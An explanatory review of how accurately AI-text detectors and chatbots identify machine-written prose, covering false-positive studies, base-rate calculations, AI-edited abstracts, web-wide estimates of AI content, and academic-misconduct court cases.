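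The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of the five most popular commercial detectors by Layton, Traynor and colleagues (2026). They gathered about 6,000 papers that researchers had submitted to leading computer-security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had LLMs write a counterpart to each, and ran the detectors on both sets. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, or from about three wrongly flagged papers to more than 4,000. The share of AI papers missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of the five detectors did well at first, but became much less reliable when the researchers asked the LLMs to use more complex vocabulary.

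Layton and colleagues call the tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", whereas Jabarian and Imas consider Pangram good enough for an institution with a strict limit on false positives. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. A range across five products includes the worst one, which someone who picks a detector without checking could well end up using. The change of vocabulary affected only the AI papers, so the two good tools missed more machine text but did not wrongly flag more human writing. Most detection fails on deliberately disguised text, and the low miss rates apply only to text that nobody has tried to disguise.

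Traynor also argues that current tools can't measure how much academic writing is AI-generated. That is true of a flag rate with no baseline, but Isley and colleagues had one. GPTZero flagged almost no applicants in the three years before ChatGPT, but in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. A constant rate of false positives can't produce such a rise. Some applicants may have picked up a chatbot's style without using one, but this probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

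### Why the results differ

Four of these studies tested current commercial detectors on human writing from before ChatGPT. The fourth, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), used a collection that includes 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres, threshold 0.5 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
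| 495 passages by well-known writers, default verdict (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Admissions essays, share of applicants with any essay labelled "AI" (Isley and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |
| 306 abstracts, threshold 0.5 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | not tested |

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If it makes no errors on n independent texts, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. That gives an upper limit of 0.15% for Pangram on Jabarian and Imas's passages, 0.6% on Epoch AI's and 1% on the abstracts. Epoch AI used five passages per author, so its texts were not fully independent and its limit should be somewhat higher. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a commentary from a British higher-education think tank, mentions a study in which 160 genuine student assignments produced no false positives.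 By the same rule, the true rate could have been almost 2%.

The rates are also measured in different ways. Isley and colleagues counted an applicant as flagged if the detector flagged any of their five or more essays, which gave it several chances to be wrong about each applicant. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 0.8% of applicants would mean about 0.16% of essays. Pudasaini and colleagues cite Turnitin's own false-positive rates as below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences, so a highlighted sentence is weaker evidence than a verdict on the whole document.

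Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human-written fiction passages in Epoch AI's test, but only 0.25% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's. Epoch AI tested a newer version of the tool, which may be quicker to flag text as AI. That would fit with its missing almost none of the AI text written from plain prompts. The type of fiction could matter too. Epoch AI used published short fiction by well-known writers, while the novels came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old and unlikely to be mistaken for a chatbot's work. Neither study can separate these two explanations. The detection threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, because Jabarian and Imas used an exceptionally low one for novels, which should have produced more false positives.

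The same detector can wrongly flag far more human writing in one genre than in another. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency detector on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. It wrongly flagged 1% of new human texts in those genres as AI-generated, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021.

A detector's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.55 on text by Claude, barely better than guessing, but at least 0.88 on text by several other models. A detector's low miss rate on one chatbot's text is therefore weak evidence that it will catch another's.

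Jabarian and Imas found that detectors did worse on shorter passages. With a threshold chosen separately for each genre, GPTZero flagged none of the human résumés, which averaged about 790 words, and 2.4% of the human Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80. Among texts written by Claude Opus 4, it missed none of the résumés and 5% of the Amazon reviews. On reviews of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% and Pangram about 2%, while Originality.ai gave no score for some. The short texts were mostly reviews, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of genre. Still, most detectors come with a recommended minimum length.

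Originality.ai's 37% miss rate on Claude Opus 4 depends on the threshold of 0.5. When Jabarian and Imas also set thresholds by the largest-gap rule described earlier, the tool missed less than 5% of any model's texts in every genre. The rule put its threshold for novels at 0.0032. The tool's scores had ranked the texts well, but many AI texts scored far below 0.5.

One study can therefore give very different impressions of the same tool. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, a summary for general readers, puts Originality.ai's miss rate between 10% and 40%, depending on the model. Those figures reflect the fixed thresholds. The lower figures, from thresholds that Jabarian and Imas chose themselves, somewhat understate the errors because they used the same texts to choose the thresholds and measure the errors. A school could copy the method only if it had its own collection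 of texts of known origin.

If Epoch AI had counted "Mixed" verdicts as catches rather than misses, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The change would have added no false positives, since neither tool returned "Mixed" for any human passage.

On the admissions essays, however, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" labels as AI and also accepted low-confidence verdicts. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they included "mixed" labels. The results may differ because ordinary applicants write less consistently than well-known authors, or because the versions differed. A user who treats "mixed" as an accusation can't rely on a false-positive rate measured for the "AI" label alone.

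Even stray text around an essay can change the verdict. Isley and colleagues reran the detector after removing headers, essay questions and formatting marks, leaving the applicants' own sentences unchanged. The label changed for 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total, and 865 of these went from AI to another label.

### AI-edited text

The tests above mostly compared purely human text with purely AI text. Karr and colleagues studied AI-edited text, using 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, of which 306 dated from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produce three new versions of each. In the first, the model rewrote the abstract without seeing the article. In the second, it could consult the article while rewriting. In the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. These are the results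 for the older papers, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Rewritten with the article at hand | 80% | 45% |
| Written new from the article | 97% | 84% |

Karr and colleagues treat the first kind of rewriting as a stand-in for the light AI help that many guidelines permit, but it was heavier than that. They prompted the model for an abstract that would "sound better and more human-like", with at least some changes, and did not restrict it to grammar. Detectors would probably flag fewer abstracts if a chatbot had corrected only the commas, but this experiment can't show how many fewer.

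The results for the newer abstracts are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the originals from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but these are not proven errors because the authors may have used a chatbot. The rates also varied by field, with Pangram's ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. They also found that abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores.

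Pangram flagged none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If scholars in these fields simply wrote in a way that looks machine-made, it should have flagged some of them. Something seems to have changed in the following decade, and the simplest explanation is that many authors in these fields started using AI. Geng and Poibeau suggest that people who read a lot of chatbot prose may also begin to write like it, and the data cannot rule this out.

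#### Is the flag a mistake?

Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts as AI-written, and whether those flags were wrong depends on what "AI-written" means. Geng and Poibeau collected definitions from the research literature, and one of them covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". By that definition, every flag was correct, and the detector's only errors were the 36% it missed. If the label means that a machine did the author's thinking, the flags were wrong, because people produced the findings and the first draft.

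Karr and colleagues accept both readings of the 64% and warn against mixing them. The figure is a detection rate for someone who wants to find AI wording, and a rate of unwelcome flags for someone whose rules allow AI polishing. Neither is a false-positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of human text untouched by AI that a detector flags.

The companies use their own definitions. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI has rewritten, as Isley and colleagues explain, so a flag on a thoroughly rewritten abstract is correct under that definition. Since version 3.0, Pangram has offered four categories: fully human, light AI assistance, moderate AI assistance and fully AI-generated. Karr and colleagues used a single score with one cut-off, which loses these distinctions, and did not test whether the finer categories are accurate.

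A cap on false positives limits how often a detector flags untouched human writing, but it does not limit flags on writing that an AI has polished. A very low cap would therefore probably not protect students who use tools such as Grammarly, although Jabarian and Imas suggest that a university could set one for that purpose. With the older abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals at the threshold of 0.5, which would have satisfied the strictest cap, but it still flagged 64% of the rewritten versions.

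These flags are best read as usually right about the wording but weak evidence of who did the work. A student who developed an argument and had a chatbot rewrite it can get the same verdict as one who asked the chatbot for the whole essay. Both broke the rules if all AI rewriting is banned, but if rewriting is allowed, the verdict can't show which of the two a student did.

This matters especially for people writing in a second language, who have more reason to ask for help with their English. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Heavier use of AI is the likely cause, since Isley and colleagues found no such gap in false positives before ChatGPT. The programme banned that use, so a correct flag meant a real violation. Where an institution permits language help, the same detector could flag far more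 international students than domestic ones for doing something the rules allow.

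## From a detector's flag to a decision

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that a person wrote it. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among the texts being checked, as well as on the detector's false-positive rate.

### What one flag is worth

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of AI texts that the detector catches) and f the false-positive rate, then:

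share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 10% of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of AI texts. The detector flags 90 of the 100 AI essays. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags nine of the 900 human essays, so 90 of its 99 flags are correct. The first row below shows this case, and the others change the share of AI-written essays or the false-positive rate.

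| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 1% | 450 | 5 | 99% |

The third row has the same detector as the first, but more of the students are honest, so over a third of the flags are wrong. Where AI use is common, a flag is much stronger evidence. In the admissions data of Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT and 56% in 2025. If its false-positive rate stayed the same, at most about one in 70 of the applicants it flagged in 2025 was a false alarm.

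A teacher rarely knows the base rate, and the detector's score doesn't include it. *Who Wrote This?* lists several possible meanings of "98% AI-generated", including the probability that AI generated the essay and the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. Only the first would answer the teacher's question, and no detector can calculate it for a particular class without assuming a base rate.

The false-positive rate is itself an estimate. Even with no errors on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, Pangram could have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, since a detector with that rate would still have a 5% chance of making no errors (0.994^495). At that rate, if 2% of the texts checked were AI-generated, about a quarter of Pangram's flags would be wrong.

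Larger samples narrow the range. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4, a newer version, flagged none of 10,000 web pages from April 2019, which puts the upper limit at 0.03%. But that limit may not hold for student essays, because error rates can vary a lot with the type of text, as the last section showed.

Small risks also add up over a degree. If an honest student submits 20 essays and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. This assumes the errors are independent, but they may not be, because the same person wrote all 20 essays. Park and colleagues found that detector scores change with style even when the author and content stay the same. A detector might therefore flag a student with a chatbot-like style repeatedly and never flag most of the others.

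In the extreme case, the detector would flag every essay by 1% of honest students and none by the rest. The average would still be 0.2 false flags per student, but an honest student's chance of ever getting one would fall from 18% to 1%. The students who were flagged would get 20 false flags each, so a teacher would be wrong to treat a second flag as confirmation of the first.

### Measuring the AI share of many texts

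The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many texts in a collection are AI-written. The flagged texts consist of the AI texts that the detector caught and the human texts that it wrongly flagged, which leads to this formula:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 12% of a school's essays. The true share of AI-generated essays is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 12.4%, which is close to the flagged share because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If the false-positive rate is 5% and the detector still flags 12%, the true share is only 8.2%. With these shares as base rates, the first formula gives about 93% of flags correct in the first case and 62% in the second.

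#### A study of the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 71 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026. From each snapshot, the researchers drew 20,000 sites, including all of the roughly 900 most central sites in the web's network of links, and then took random pages from each site. This gave them 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text. They weighted the results to match the make-up of the whole archive.

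They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text. The thresholds were meant to give 1% false positives. But on pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. As a check, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which the open model had flagged.

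The researchers used the old pages to measure a false-positive rate for each kind of page. Detection rates were harder to establish, because nobody knows which recent pages are AI-written. They took those rates from collections of labelled texts. On these, the open model detected about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of AI texts in other languages. They left out one collection because the model's training data came from it. Including it would have made the detector look better and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth.

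A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the AI share together. For August 2026, it put the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It also varied widely between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
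|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

The interval understates the uncertainty because it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were true. Visokay and colleagues also tried 16 other versions of the model. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that let the error rates change once after 2021 and let the AI share change over time. It rose to 27.7% when the error rates could not change, although that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-positive rate keep drifting, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and recent pages alone are not enough to tell which. The 23.6% estimate therefore depends on the assumption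 that false positives did not keep rising after 2022. This is plausible, since the detectors themselves stayed the same, but people may have started to write more like chatbots.

Other published figures differ partly because the studies sampled different pages. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Graphite, which classed nearly half of a sample of English-language articles as mainly AI-generated, and one by the Pew Research Center, which reported 10% for English-language pages. Graphite studied newly published articles, whereas Pew sampled pages of any age and did not correct for the detector's errors.

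#### Can anyone measure this?

Layton, Traynor and colleagues tested five commercial detectors on computer-security papers and would reject the whole exercise. The University of Florida quotes Traynor on studies that report how much academic work is AI-generated: "we actually don't have tools to measure any of ...".

Correction partly resolves this objection. Even a high false-positive rate does little harm if it is known and well below the detection rate, because the formula subtracts it. But the estimate becomes unreliable when the two rates are close. The worst false-positive rate in Layton and colleagues' test was 68.6%. If a detector with that rate caught 70% of AI texts, the formula's denominator would be only 0.014, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimate by about 71 points.

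In their experiment, complex vocabulary made even the two good detectors miss far more AI text. Detection rates from standard test collections may therefore be too high for the web, where some authors disguise their use of AI, and the estimated share of AI text would then be too low. This is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but not the growth.

Another method estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection without judging individual texts. Weixin Liang, who led the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, did this by finding the mixture of human and AI writing that best matches the collection's word frequencies. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) explains that some adjectives became far more common in peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The chance of a sentence containing "meticulous", for example, rose 34.7-fold.

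Liang's method estimated the share of AI text with an error below 2.4% on test mixtures of LLM-written reviews and human reviews from before ChatGPT. DetectGPT's estimates barely changed with the true share, which supports Layton and colleagues' distrust of weak detectors. But Liang's results show that the AI share of a collection can be measured, at least when the collection is similar to the texts used to set up the method. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share rose sharply in reviews for machine-learning conferences but not significantly in reviews for the Nature family of journals. A general change in English usage would probably have affected both, so it is unlikely to explain the rise.

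### What institutions have done with flags

The decision by several British universities to stop using Turnitin is weak evidence about the accuracy of its detector. The University of Southampton's stated reason, in its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*, is the company's plan to use student submissions to train AI. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*, reports that Newcastle and Westminster will not renew their contracts either. UCL is reviewing its use of the service, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). In the United States, Arcadia University let its AI detection contract lapse on legal advice because of new terms, according to its page *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

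The University of Kentucky has no licence for an AI detector, and CELT, its centre for supporting teaching staff, does not recommend using one for assessment. One reason is that a score can't distinguish a paragraph that AI wrote from one that a student drafted and AI cleaned up. Another is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more authority than it deserves, which can affect even staff who know a detector's limits. The centre also warns that staff need students' consent before uploading their work to a company that has no contract with the university. Still, it acknowledges that some instructors use detectors carefully and openly.

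Editors use detectors too. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that some writers say editors have falsely accused them after a detector flagged their work. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. How strong such a flag is as evidence depends heavily on which detector produced it, as Epoch AI's results for fiction showed.

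#### In court

The courts in these disputes looked mainly at the institution's evidence and procedure. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled Adelphi University's finding against a first-year student whose history essay Turnitin had scored as 100% AI. The student, who is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor, denied that AI wrote it and submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university still ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

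Marber found that the university had ignored the student's evidence and denied him an adviser. The official who issued the finding had also decided the appeal. The professor who made the accusation had later emailed the student to suggest that he contest it, and Marber thought this undermined the case. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

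The ruling did not decide how accurate Turnitin is or who wrote the essay. The two scores of 0% deserved consideration, but their weight depends on how often those detectors miss AI text. According to the professor, the student also said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. If Grammarly reworded the essay, a flag could have been correct about the wording even though the student wrote the original.

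Two other students overturned decisions against them in 2026. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who successfully appealed an F. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026) that the Supreme Court of Tatarstan confirmed that a university had unlawfully expelled a linguistics student on suspicion of using AI for her thesis.

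Universities have won such cases too. The law firm Steptoe contrasts the Adelphi ruling with Yang v. Neprash, in which a federal court in Minnesota sided with the University of Minnesota, which had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references.

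Fabricated references are persuasive evidence of AI use because anyone can look them up, but they don't prove that AI wrote the whole text. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose reference list contained AI errors. He said they appeared when he had ChatGPT reorganise the list, and he said he had an earlier version without them. The university also suspected three citations in the main text whose sources were missing from the list. A judge at the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education cases, searched for the three sources online and found them all. The court cleared the student of fraud, but was less lenient with two other students that summer.

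Disputes that reach a court or the news are a small and unusual selection, so these outcomes can't show how often flags are wrong.

### Evidence that can corroborate a flag

Further evidence can be combined with a flag by using odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI wrote the text / chance of it if a person did)

If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 90. When 2% of texts are AI-generated, a flag raises those odds from 2:98 to about 1.8:1, which is the 65% probability in the earlier table.

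Now suppose the student has a version history showing hours of gradual editing. As made-up figures, say that 80% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI could produce one. A dishonest student could do so by typing out a chatbot's answer by hand. The history divides the odds that AI wrote the essay by eight, and the probability falls to 19%. If the history instead shows that the whole essay was pasted in at once, and this is five times as common among AI users, the probability rises to 90%. A missing history is weaker evidence, because an honest student may have written in a program that doesn't keep one.

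The formula can be applied repeatedly only if each new piece of evidence is independent of the last. A teacher's feeling that the essay "sounds like ChatGPT" adds little to a flag, since both may be responses to the same style. A second detector can add more if it works differently. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. If the same independence holds for essays, two such detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would both flag only about one human-written essay in 10,000.

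A detector's flag concerns the wording of the work, but talking with the student about its argument and sources can show whether they understand the content. Their answers don't prove who wrote the text, though. A student who answers well may have had a chatbot reword their own ideas, and an honest student may answer poorly because they are nervous or have forgotten the details.

In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade developing plagiarism-detection tools, proposes building this evidence into the assessment itself by having universities assess how students develop and defend their work. He cites the 61% false-positive rate from the 2023 TOEFL study, but that rate doesn't describe the best current detectors. His stronger argument is that a university can produce the source of a copied paragraph at a hearing but has no comparable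 evidence to support a detector's score.

Kentucky's centre also suggests setting intermediate deadlines and asking students to talk about their work. It advises instructors to say in advance that they may ask for a meeting. But it warns that collecting evidence of the writing process can burden students and take a lot of staff time. It strongly discourages hiding instructions in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

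### The case for a first screen

Without a detector, teachers and editors will still suspect people, and their suspicions are less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge a set of essays, about half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classed 68% as AI-written. The officers' suspicion therefore roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written, whereas a flag from the detector in the example multiplies them by 90. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, because the study treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct, but the gap is very large.

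A detector is most useful as a first screen, where a flag leads only to a closer look. In the first example, the school would look more closely at 99 of its 1,000 essays, including nine by honest students. Those nine should lead to a short meeting or a request for drafts, not a failed course. The detector would also miss ten AI essays, so about 1% of the unflagged essays would be AI-written. Kentucky's centre points out that such misses mean some students face scrutiny that others escape.

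Screening with a detector works best where the rules ban all AI-generated wording. If students may use AI to polish their English, most of the school's meetings about flagged work could be with students who did nothing wrong.

A school can also check the false-positive rate for its own students by running the detector on essays from before ChatGPT, if it has permission to upload them. If the detector flags none of 300 essays by different students, the true rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 essays with no flags.

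## Asking a chatbot who wrote a text

A teacher without a detector can paste an essay into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. In 2023, the answer was almost useless as evidence. That May, a lecturer at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' final assignments and, according to press reports, withheld grades after it answered that it had. ChatGPT had no record of its past output to check, and nobody had shown that it could recognise AI-generated text.

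### Early failures

Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether news articles came from an AI or a person. Nineteen older language models generated the AI articles. For most of these models, GPT-3.5 recognised fewer than half of the articles. GPT-4 recognised about 97% or more, but it also labelled over 95% of the human articles, from CNN and The Washington Post, as AI-generated. GPT-4's "AI" label therefore multiplied the odds of AI authorship by at most 1.05.

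GPT-4 made almost no such mistakes on human articles from The New York Times. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that stray characters in the first collection caused its mistakes there. GPT-3.5 misjudged some articles when the researchers gave it a fixed list of answers, but judged the same articles correctly when they asked without one. When tested on 2,000 articles it had generated, GPT-3.5 identified two as AI-written.

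Baidya and colleagues found a similar weakness in small language models, whose verdicts changed when "yes" meant human instead of AI. A model that was judging the text would have swapped its yeses and noes, leaving its verdicts the same.

Newer models can fail too if they are small. Karr and colleagues tried GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, on the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 for which Pangram and GPTZero had produced no false positives. It wrongly flagged 46.7% of them as AI-generated. Even if it caught every AI text, its flag would only double the odds that a text was AI-generated, about as much as the admissions officers' suspicions did.

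### Readers who could tell

The text contained clues to who wrote it that some people could already find. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as The New York Times, and an LLM wrote the other half using the same titles.

Four of the readers never used chatbots, or never used them for writing. On a first set of 60 articles, they did about as well as chance, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 52% of the human ones, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. These five judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about one article.

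The experienced readers knew which words and phrases chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

Experienced readers differ widely in accuracy, which a vote of five hides. In the hardest set, for which Russell and colleagues told OpenAI's o1-pro to write in a more human way, one of the five readers caught none of the 30 AI articles, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones. A school that relies on one colleague who is good at spotting AI text won't get the accuracy of the group.

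GPT-4o did worse than the group on the same 300 articles. It caught 71% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones, but it caught only two of the 30 AI articles in the hardest set. The researchers then gave it a guide compiled from the experienced readers' explanations and had it reason before answering. This time it caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 10% of the human ones, but it caught only one of the 30.

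### The models of 2026

Chatbots improved quickly after that. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs gave successive models the same 100 examples. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, all from spring 2025, got between 62% and 71% right, and by early 2026 both the GPT and the Claude series were above 90%. In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a test by Fein on private writing samples. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors in that test, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026).

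Desai and colleagues then ran a much larger test, which they published in November. They separated a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. Either can come from a person or a model, so there are four kinds of text:

- human ideas in human prose
- AI ideas in AI prose
- human ideas in AI prose, which includes any human draft that an AI has edited
- AI ideas in human prose, as when someone retells a chatbot's story in their own words

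The texts came from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Every model received the same prompt and one text, with no web access or examples. It had to list observations with quotations, weigh them in an argument, and then estimate the AI's share in the ideas and in the prose. A share of 0.5 or more counted as a verdict of AI.

The researchers gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, a sample of 860 texts. These are some of the results, averaged so that each of the four kinds of text counts equally:

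| Model | Released | Prose right | Ideas right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

Tossing two coins would get both answers right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download. The averaging exaggerates how far it trails Fable, because only 50 texts in the sample had AI ideas in human prose, and each of them counts about six times as much as an AI-edited text. If every text counts the same, Kimi gets both answers right 73% of the time and Fable 89%.

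Ten models, not including Fable, also judged the full collection of 36,427 texts. The table gives the share of verdicts on the prose that were correct for some of them, with Pangram for comparison:

| Tool | Human texts | Fully AI texts | Human ideas in AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
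| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.8% | 91.1% | 68.3% |

The best chatbots match Pangram on text that is purely human or purely AI. They are also cheaper, at about $27 per 1,000 texts for GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram. AI-edited text is harder for them, and they mistook nearly a fifth of it for human writing. Some of those edits were tiny. The lightest version in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words, and few people would call that AI writing. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on AI-edited text because the company defines AI editing differently than they do.

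The false-positive rate matters most to anyone who might be accused. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten. The difference between Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon is too small to rank them, since a tool with one error in 9,687 could have a true rate of up to about 0.05%.

#### Whose ideas?

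Detectors that flag AI wording can't show who came up with the ideas, but a chatbot can be asked to judge this. On texts with human ideas in AI prose, Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the ideas to a person 98% of the time, and on fully AI texts it attributed them to an AI 94.5% of the time. Across all four kinds of text, the best chatbots averaged 89% to 90% on ideas, slightly above the 87% of IdeaLens, a detector trained for this purpose.

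The reverse case, in which people write up a model's ideas in their own words, is much harder. Carbon recognised the ideas as AI's only 62% of the time. That figure comes from just 50 short stories, so it is weak evidence for cases where a student gets an argument from a chatbot and writes the essay unaided.

#### Why they improved

Desai and colleagues think the improvement comes partly from exposure. Recent models train on a web that contains a great deal of AI text, which gives them exposure similar to that of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers. Accuracy also correlates strongly with a model's general ability (0.94 across 61 models). Newer models have both more ability and more exposure, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

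### How far the result holds

The very low false-positive rates apply to clean English text. Before calculating them, Desai and colleagues set aside 2,002 of the 11,689 human texts, which included all the non-English texts and the web pages that seemed to contain machine translation or AI summaries. On the complete set, Gemini 4 Carbon misjudged about 0.3%, or some 35 texts, so nearly all of its errors were among those 2,002. Some of these may not have been errors, since machine translation is a kind of machine writing. Still, 0.01% is not a safe assumption for the false-positive rate on an essay in Polish.

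The models may also have seen these public datasets in training, so the researchers tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories newer than the models' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. Vals AI's private samples are further evidence that memorization does not explain the result.

A test on recent news was less reassuring. It used 1,000 American articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after every model tested had been released. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so Desai and colleagues used Pangram's labels as the standard. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of the AI group and 1.8% of the human group as AI, while Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78% and 0.5%.

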